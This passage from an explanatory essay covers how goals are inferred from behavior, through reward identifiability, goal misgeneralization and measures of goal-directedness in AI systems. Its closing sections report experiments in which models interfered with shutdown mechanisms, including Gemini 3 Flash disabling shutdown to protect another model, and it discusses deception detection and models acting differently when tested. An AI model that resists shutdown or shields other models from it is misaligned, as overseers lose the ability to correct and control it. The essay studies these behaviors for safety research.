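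The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A can cure only patients who have a hidden condition, and treatment B only those who don't. The experimenter raises the probability $\alpha$ of the condition until the doctor switches from B to A. If the doctor switches at $\alpha=0.4$, then $0.4$ times A's cure rate must equal $0.6$ times B's, so the doctor believes that B works two thirds as well as A.

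The experimenter can make that inference only because they already know that the doctor wants to cure patients. A doctor who wanted to keep patients ill would need different beliefs to switch at the same point. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the beliefs from behavior requires further assumptions.

A policy model can be a rule that reaches the charger after every rewiring without mentioning a goal. By the theorem, the rule's responses would then carry the same information about the corridor as a causal model does. The rule predicts the same behavior as the charger goal in every test, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

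### Equivalent rewards that stop being equivalent

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$. The added terms cancel along any path, so the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original, even after someone changes the dynamics (where the actions lead).

The same isn't true if we write the shaped reward as a function of the state and action alone. To do that, we have to average over the next states, using the dynamics we know:

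$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If the dynamics change to $T_{\text{new}}$, this reward differs from a properly shaped one by

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)-T_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s').$$

The difference is zero if $\Phi$ is constant, but otherwise it usually depends on the action, so it can change which action is best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to explain why an inferred reward can fit an expert perfectly and still produce the wrong behavior in a new environment. (Their coauthor is Sergey Levine, not the mathematician.)

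In the corridor, we can start with a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 5 and let $\Phi$ be the value of each cell for a robot whose goal is the charger, which is 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 and 10 for cells 1 to 5. Going from cell 3 to cell 4 earns $0.9\times10-9=0$, and going from cell 3 to cell 2 earns $0.9\times8.1-9=-1.71$. Before the swap, both ways of writing this reward give 0 for the right button in cell 3 and −1.71 for the left, but after the swap they give different rewards.

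| How the reward is written | Left button in cell 3, now leading to cell 4 | Right button in cell 3, now leading to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As a function of both cells | 0 | −1.71 |
| As a function of the cell and the button | −1.71 | 0 |

A robot with the first reward still goes to the charger, but a robot with the second keeps pressing the right button, because that earns 0 in every cell and the left button always earns a negative reward. The second reward is a copy of the old policy, even though we derived it from the charger. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their learning method returns a reward of this kind, the logarithm of the expert's policy.

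The charger reward can fail in the same way without any shaping. If an engineer writes it as "1 for pressing the right button in cells 4 and 5", she gets the correct behavior in the old corridor. After the buttons are swapped, the same function rewards the robot for leaving the charger. To predict what a robot whose goal is to reach the charger will do after the swap, she has to write the reward in terms of where the robot arrives.

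Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by making the reward depend only on the current state. If the true reward also has this form, and the conditions we saw earlier hold (the expert is soft-optimal and moves link all the states), the inferred reward equals the true one up to a constant, so it gives the right policy under any dynamics. Their converse claim, that only a state-only reward can do this, is wrong when rewards may depend on the next state, because adding a shaping term that depends on both the current and next states gives a counterexample.

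### How far a small change can go

When the reward may depend on where a move leads, a tiny change in the dynamics can have a large effect. On the slippery floor in cell 3, where a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8, one reward gives 1 for arriving in cell 4 and 0 for slipping. Another gives 36.8 for arriving and −143.2 for slipping. Both average 0.8, so the robot behaves the same under either. If the chance of slipping rises from 20 to 21 percent, the first average falls to 0.79 and the second to −1.

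*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a general version of this result. For any reward, any change in the dynamics, and any choice of average rewards for the state-action pairs that the change affects, some other reward is equivalent to the first under the old dynamics and has the chosen averages under the new ones. So in the worst case, a perfect fit in the old environment places no limit on the average reward inferred for those pairs in the new one.

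*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example on a grid with a slippery floor, where a move to the right lands straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1 for the move. When the floor dries and every move goes straight, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

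The paper shows that changing the discount can do similar damage. Suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or through a midpoint. We add 90 to the reward for going to the midpoint and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount of 0.9, the two changes cancel, because $90-0.9\times100=0$. With a discount of 0.8, they leave a bonus of 10 for the detour, and scaling up both changes by the same factor would increase that bonus.

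These are worst cases, and some of them depend on strange rewards. If we require both rewards on the slippery floor to lie between −1 and 1, and to average 0.8 as before, the average after the change must lie between 0.79 and 0.8025. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that restrictions on the reward can avoid some of its negative results, as long as the true reward satisfies them. A good fit in the old environment doesn't show that it does, so the observer needs some other reason to believe the restrictions hold.

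### Learned rewards in changed environments

Fu and colleagues compared learned rewards with a copied policy in simulation. They trained an expert on a known reward, then gave several learning methods the expert's demonstrations but not the reward. The copying method was generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. Their own method also learns a reward.

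They first tested the methods on the tasks in the demonstrations, using 50 demonstrations for each task. The scores show how much of the true reward each method earned, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Copied policy | Learned reward on states and actions | Learned reward on states only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
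| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

Fu and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns negligible. These results alone give no reason to infer a reward, and even less reason to restrict it to states, since that restriction cut the score on the half-cheetah by about half.

They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, so that it could run forward only with a very different gait. The copied policy, which had been close to optimal for the intact ant, scored −58.8 and didn't move forward at all. An ant newly trained on the state-only reward turned to face forward, crawled on its two hind legs and scored 130.3. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was far from perfect.

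In another experiment, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go around on the left, and in the test it had to go around on the right. The copied policy and the rewards that could depend on actions sent it along the old route, which was now blocked. Only the reward that the paper's method learned from states alone got it to the target consistently.

They also generated random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which the expert received a reward of 1 for each action taken from one particular state. The state-only method recovered this reward. When they replaced the transition probabilities with new ones, planning with the recovered reward was optimal, while planning with the state-action reward was only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

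In these tests, performance on the original task poorly predicted performance after a change. But the experiments don't show that goals explain behavior better than habits in general, because the researchers gave every expert a goal. The state-only restriction also suited these tasks. It would have ruled out the true reward for an expert rewarded for pressing a particular button.

### Car taxes and road routes

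With real people, researchers can't look up the true reward, and it is harder to make a fair comparison with a model that has no goals. Rawat and Rust use the study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues to explain why economists infer preferences. A model that only summarizes purchases can sometimes predict the effect of a new tax by treating the tax rate as an input. But it needs past data with enough different rates, and Denmark's tax on new cars had varied little.

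The purchase record therefore resembled the copied reward with no entry for cell 6. Gillingham and colleagues could make predictions that a summary of past purchases couldn't, but they had no goal-free prediction to compare them with. Rawat and Rust liken such simulations to crash tests. A simulation shows what the inferred preferences imply, but someone would have to change the tax to find out whether Danes would respond that way.

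The improvement in route quality that Rawat and Rust report comes from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The problem involved hundreds of millions of states, so the computation needed for planning was a serious constraint. The researchers found a trade-off between planners without randomness, which need less computation, and random policies, which are more robust. They developed a method that lets an engineer adjust this balance by changing the planning horizon. The planner in this goal model was therefore partly an engineering choice, not something inferred from drivers.

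The improvement is good evidence that an inferred reward can be useful for recommending routes. It would support a goal over a copied policy only if the reward model outperformed a model trained to copy the same trips, on roads or in traffic that neither model had seen.

Inferring a reward first isn't always an advantage. A reward learned from a set of data can't contain more information than the data, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) argues, based partly on experiments with language models, that inferring one helps when good behavior is easier to recognize than to produce. A simple reward then takes less data to learn, and the learner only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In the corridor this would help very little, because "press right" is as simple as "reach the charger". It could help much more in a city, where a few preferences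 about roads can replace a separate instruction for every intersection.

### Two goals behind the same training behavior

Even a goal that fits perfectly and is easy to describe can be the wrong one. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as evidence that agents often don't adopt the reward they were trained on as their goal. One environment was CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

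"Wants the coin" and "wants to reach the end of the level" both fit what the agents did in training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. These goals correspond to the first two rows of the corridor table, "wants the charger" and "wants to be in cell 5", which predict different behavior once the charger is moved.

The agents' behavior was strong evidence that their goal wasn't to get the coin, but it didn't show that their goal was to reach the end of the level. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would also take them to the end of such a level. To distinguish that habit from a goal, the researchers would need a test like the swapped buttons, or a level whose end is on the left.

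Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on what an observer can infer from the agent's known behavior about how it will behave in an environment where no one has observed it. Collecting more data in the original environment can't get the observer past these limits. She has to test the agent elsewhere or know something about it that she didn't learn from its behavior.

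### Refitting after each test

A critic may object that a reward can be fitted to any test result once it is known. Suppose the robot passes both tests, pressing left after the charger moves and left after the buttons are swapped. The critic adds the charger's position and the wiring to the state and defines a new reward that favors whatever moves the robot made. This reward fits both tests perfectly, so it again matches the data as well as the goal model does, and the critic can repeat the procedure after every future test.

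He is right that the new reward fits. But before the first test, his copied reward wrongly predicted a press of the right button. The new reward is a different hypothesis, chosen because the old one failed, so its fit doesn't undo the failed prediction. The observer who named the charger as the goal beforehand predicted both results without changing the hypothesis.

Suppose the observer next restores the wiring and puts the charger in cell 3. The charger goal predicts that the robot will move right from cells 1 and 2 and left from cells 4 and 5 (in cell 3 the two moves are equally good). The critic again has a problem, because his reward has no entries for this charger position. If he guesses among the 16 possible patterns of moves for the other four cells, each equally likely, he has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. So if an error-free robot makes all four moves the charger goal predicts,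 the result favors that goal over his guess by 16 to 1.

The same standard applies to an observer who explains the robot's behavior by a goal. If the charger moves, the robot still presses right, and she then says that it really wanted to be in cell 5, she has refitted her model too. She can also protect the original goal by saying that the robot didn't notice the change or planned badly this time. To make a prediction that can fail, she has to specify the reward, the planner and the robot's knowledge before the test.

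## How goal claims about AI systems are tested

Researchers have proposed several ways to test whether an AI system pursues a goal. The meaning of a high score depends on which goals the researchers allowed, what goal-free explanation they compared those goals with, and whether they fitted the goal to the same behavior they scored.

### A score for how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. A system is goal-directed, on their definition, to the extent that a goal helps predict its actions. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, which here is the total reward over a run, they define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as

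$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac1k\Big)\Big],$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. For each amount of reward that a policy could earn on average, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy that earns it. In a Markov decision process these are the soft-optimal policies at every level of competence, including policies that do as badly as possible. The last term subtracts what an observer would score by guessing that the system picks its actions uniformly at random.

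In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. The soft-optimal policy that predicts this best also runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$. Random guessing scores $\log0.5=-0.69$, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, but so does a mouse that always runs away, so MEG can't distinguish wanting the cheese from wanting to avoid it. They mention that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this, but that would require assuming that the system plans well.

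Now suppose that $U$ may be a reward copied from a policy without randomness, with 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. Every state then offers the same future, so only the immediate reward affects the choice. A soft-optimal chooser with rationality $\beta$ (which is $1/\lambda$) takes the policy's action with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1},$$

which approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. Each decision contributes $\log1-\log\frac1k=\log k$, and no policy can score more than that per decision. For 20 moves in the corridor, the maximum is $20\log2=13.86$. The robot that always moves right gets it, and so does the one that shuttles pointlessly between two cells.

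For a noisy policy, the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ reproduces the action probabilities exactly, and the MEG score becomes $\log k$ minus the entropy of the policy, where $k$ is the number of available actions. A robot that can go left or right and goes right 90 percent of the time scores 0.37 per move. If the reward can be copied from the policy in this way, MEG measures only how predictable the system is.

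MacDermott and colleagues concede that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and that scoring a language model against the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They therefore let the utility depend only on chosen target variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment. But if the target is the whole sequence of cells the corridor robot visits, an observer can work out each move from the next cell, so a reward copied from the robot's behavior is still possible. Requiring each cell to have a fixed reward excludes some behavior, but we saw earlier that for 30 of the 32 deterministic policies, some such reward makes that policy the only optimal one.

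MEG's comparison with random choice is also a weak test. If a habit of moving right and a desire for the charger both predict an agent's moves without error, they beat random guessing by exactly the same amount. Orseau and colleagues instead compared their agents with a mixture of rules. When the goal is unknown, MEG uses the utility function in the class that best fits the behavior and scores it on that same behavior, so the score is an in-sample fit with no penalty for flexibility. The agents trained on CoinRun could have scored well both for wanting the coin and for wanting the end of the level.

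An experiment in the paper shows how much the class of goals matters. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small windy grid with a cliff, and enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four in each direction. This made the task easier, so more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of optimization. The score for the true reward therefore fell. But the score stayed high when they fitted a neural network that could represent any reward over states. The optimal policy went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for just those squares fitted it better than the true reward did.

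In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) average over goals instead of picking the one that fits best. They take the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and divide it by the probability of drawing that policy directly at random. A reward function that copies the policy therefore counts only in proportion to its chance of being drawn. Since these probabilities are hard to compute, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay in place, which optimal policies tended to do less often.

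They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, some with feedback on one token and others with feedback on every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even on a second set of math problems. This shows that the two kinds of training affected the models' internal activity differently. It supports the conclusion that the model trained on one token is more goal-directed only if one accepts their analogy between one-token feedback and a reward that arrives rarely.

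### Performance compared with ability

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by first measuring what the model can do. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

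Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimeters high. A random pair averages 16 centimeters. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17.5 but actually averages 17, its score is $1/1.5$, or 0.67.

The real tasks used three to five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the height. Besides building a tall tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. They first named an arrangement, then built it while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text appeared. A last task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately, such as estimating one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations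 for each task and setting to calculate how well a model with those skills should do.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities, but most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

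This design avoids the trouble with copied rewards. The researchers name the goal in the prompt before the model acts, and they estimate the model's abilities from separate trials, so a low score is possible. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

But the baseline is again random choice. A program that always measures each block 20 times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1 on the first task, even though a short list of instructions describes it completely. A high score shows that a system reliably does what the goal requires, regardless of what produces the behavior.

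Low scores are also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal quite well. The method also assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones, and that a model that can do each part of a task knows how to combine them. The researchers checked the second assumption in the logs, and on three tasks they had to remind models that their first idea might not be the best.

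### What access to internals adds

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a model's behavior and examine its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of grid mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Each map showed the whole maze, so the model did not need to explore or remember.

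On 7-by-7 grids, 97 percent of the system's moves were optimal, compared with 79 percent on 15-by-15 grids. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This result is evidence against simple habits such as "go right", which a rotation would expose, but not against a rule that responds to where the goal is.

In another test, the researchers put a useless key in the maze. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys matter in games. "It wants to reach the goal square" summarizes the model's behavior well, but it leaves out a tendency that appeared only when the researchers added the key.

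The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activity before it began to reason. The better probe identified about 70 percent of the cells correctly and usually put the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. The researchers could then check whether a move that was wrong in the real maze was right on the map the model seemed to have.

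On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 percent were right on that map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some matches would occur by chance, because any given move from the middle of an open grid is optimal for nearly half of all possible goal positions. The model's moves also matched the true maze more often than the decoded one, about 87 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues got higher figures by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra candidate also makes a move more likely to count as optimal.

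Other probes could predict some of the model's later moves. After the model had reasoned, the best one predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. So the model's activity contains information about several upcoming moves, but a probe could also find such information in a system carrying out a fixed routine.

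Access to internals helps most in finding out what information a system has. Behavior doesn't show whether a robot that goes the wrong way has a different goal or a wrong map. A map decoded from the system's internals is evidence about which it is, but not yet evidence that the system uses the map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the positions their probes had read had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or just before the answer. They describe the causal link between the decoded map and the model's choices as an open problem.

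Even a proven link would not settle whether the system is planning, because a rule such as "move towards the square marked as the goal" needs the same map that a planner needs. Evidence for planning would have to show something that only planning requires. For example, researchers might find that the system compares several routes, and that altering its estimate of one route's length changes which route it chooses.

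### Three skeptical arguments

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They give the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. All its movements are equally good for getting cheese, so searching and wandering look the same. MEG is zero here, but they object that zero is also the highest possible score, which makes every behavior as goal-directed as any other. MacDermott and colleagues, however, interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide. An experiment that can't distinguish searching from wandering should provide none, and a sensible next step is to add cheese to the grid so that the two behaviors can be compared.

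They also ask how to tell whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese it can eat today. Experimenters can distinguish some of these goals by offering a different piece, or one that the mouse can't eat until tomorrow. They can never try every variation, so anyone making a claim about a goal has to state which variations the claim covers.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against probes with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a separate classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task each network had learned. They attribute this to the many different ways networks can implement the same goal. The result is a reason for caution when comparing weights across networks, but Arghal and colleagues read activity within one model, where they could recover at least the approximate position of the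 goal.

A score depends on which goals and rival explanations the researchers consider, as Orseau and colleagues also accept. But the score isn't arbitrary, because two observers who use the same classes and weights will get the same result, and new behavior can prove their predictions wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

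Another difficulty is that we often know neither a language model's beliefs nor its goals. By contrast, if we know what an animal wants, such as food, we can infer what it believes from what it does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why not knowing either matters for detecting strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and those labels depend on what the model believes and wants.

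Their example of a dog shows how a learned response can look like a strategy. The dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, but plays once it is in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing what the prompt says about other people's beliefs and checking whether the model's answers change as they would if it were following a strategy.

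Smith and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that changing a prompt may do more than the researchers intended. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a published honesty test, in which it was a secret service agent questioned by the president. It answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When another prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it usually kept to that identity even after being asked to stop role-playing, and they think the prompt may have changed what it believed. A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so researchers have to check separately how the model understood each prompt. Smith and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution, but they suggest that systems that act, such as coding agents, may be easier to interpret because their actions can contradict what they say.

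Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that can detect signs that they are being tested. He proves that if two hypotheses about a system predict the same behavior in every situation that a finite test covers, and different behavior elsewhere, no result of the test can distinguish them. This limits what a passed test can establish, much as a long record from the old corridor couldn't show what the robot would do after someone moved the charger. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro says he doesn't mean it as a universal impossibility result.

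The answer is partly to change the test. If the tests include situations where the hypotheses disagree, the theorem no longer applies to those two. Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use. If $I$ is the information that its observations carry about which of the two it is in, and both are equally likely beforehand, then for any kind of behavior $B$

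$$|P_{\text{test}}(B)-P_{\text{use}}(B)|\le\sqrt{2I}.$$

With $I=0.005$ (in natural units), the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so tests that closely resemble real use are informative about it. But a difference of 0.1 would still be large for a dangerous action, and researchers have to estimate $I$ before relying on the bound.

### Models that resisted shutdown

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a 2025 report by Palisade Research, describes experiments in which models faced being shut down before they finished a set of problems. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. After the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still interfered with shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

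One explanation is that these models want to keep running. The table compares it with three others.

| Explanation | Unclear which instruction comes first | Prompt clearly puts shutdown first | No task left to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep running | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Wants above all to finish the task | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Wants to follow instructions, and takes the task to be the main one | Resists | Complies | Complies |
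| Has a habit of removing whatever interrupts a task | Resists | Resists | Complies |

The original result is consistent with every row of the table. Google DeepMind's 2025 reanalysis, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested the situation in the second column. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted shutdown.

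For that model and setup, the result is good evidence against a desire to keep running that overrides clear instructions. The result would also fit a weaker desire that gives way to a clear instruction. But anyone who proposes that weaker desire after seeing the result has changed the explanation to fit it and needs a new prediction, such as that the model will resist shutdown when it has no task and no instruction about shutdown. The model's written reasoning also supports the team's interpretation, though Smith and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

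The result doesn't favor an explanation without goals, since following instructions is also a goal. Partly for this reason, a commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that the analysis missed the interesting point. Avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals, so it matters most whether a model works this out and acts on it, even if its goal came from its instructions. The reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that Gemini valued its own survival, but it doesn't address this concern.

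Clearer wording hasn't removed the behavior in every case. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports large differences between models and between wordings, based on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. None of the four explanations in the table predicts this difference between the system prompt and the user's message.

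Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a follow-up in which Palisade told models that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade said that ambiguous instructions couldn't be the whole explanation. That seems right for Grok 4, but the result doesn't establish a survival drive, because a model that wanted above all to finish its task would also be expected to resist under this instruction, as would a model with a habit of finishing tasks.

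More recent evidence is also mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a history of good interactions with the other model. The team reported that its prompts did not stress the importance of goals. If that is right, such emphasis can't explain the result, but role-play and learned associations still could.
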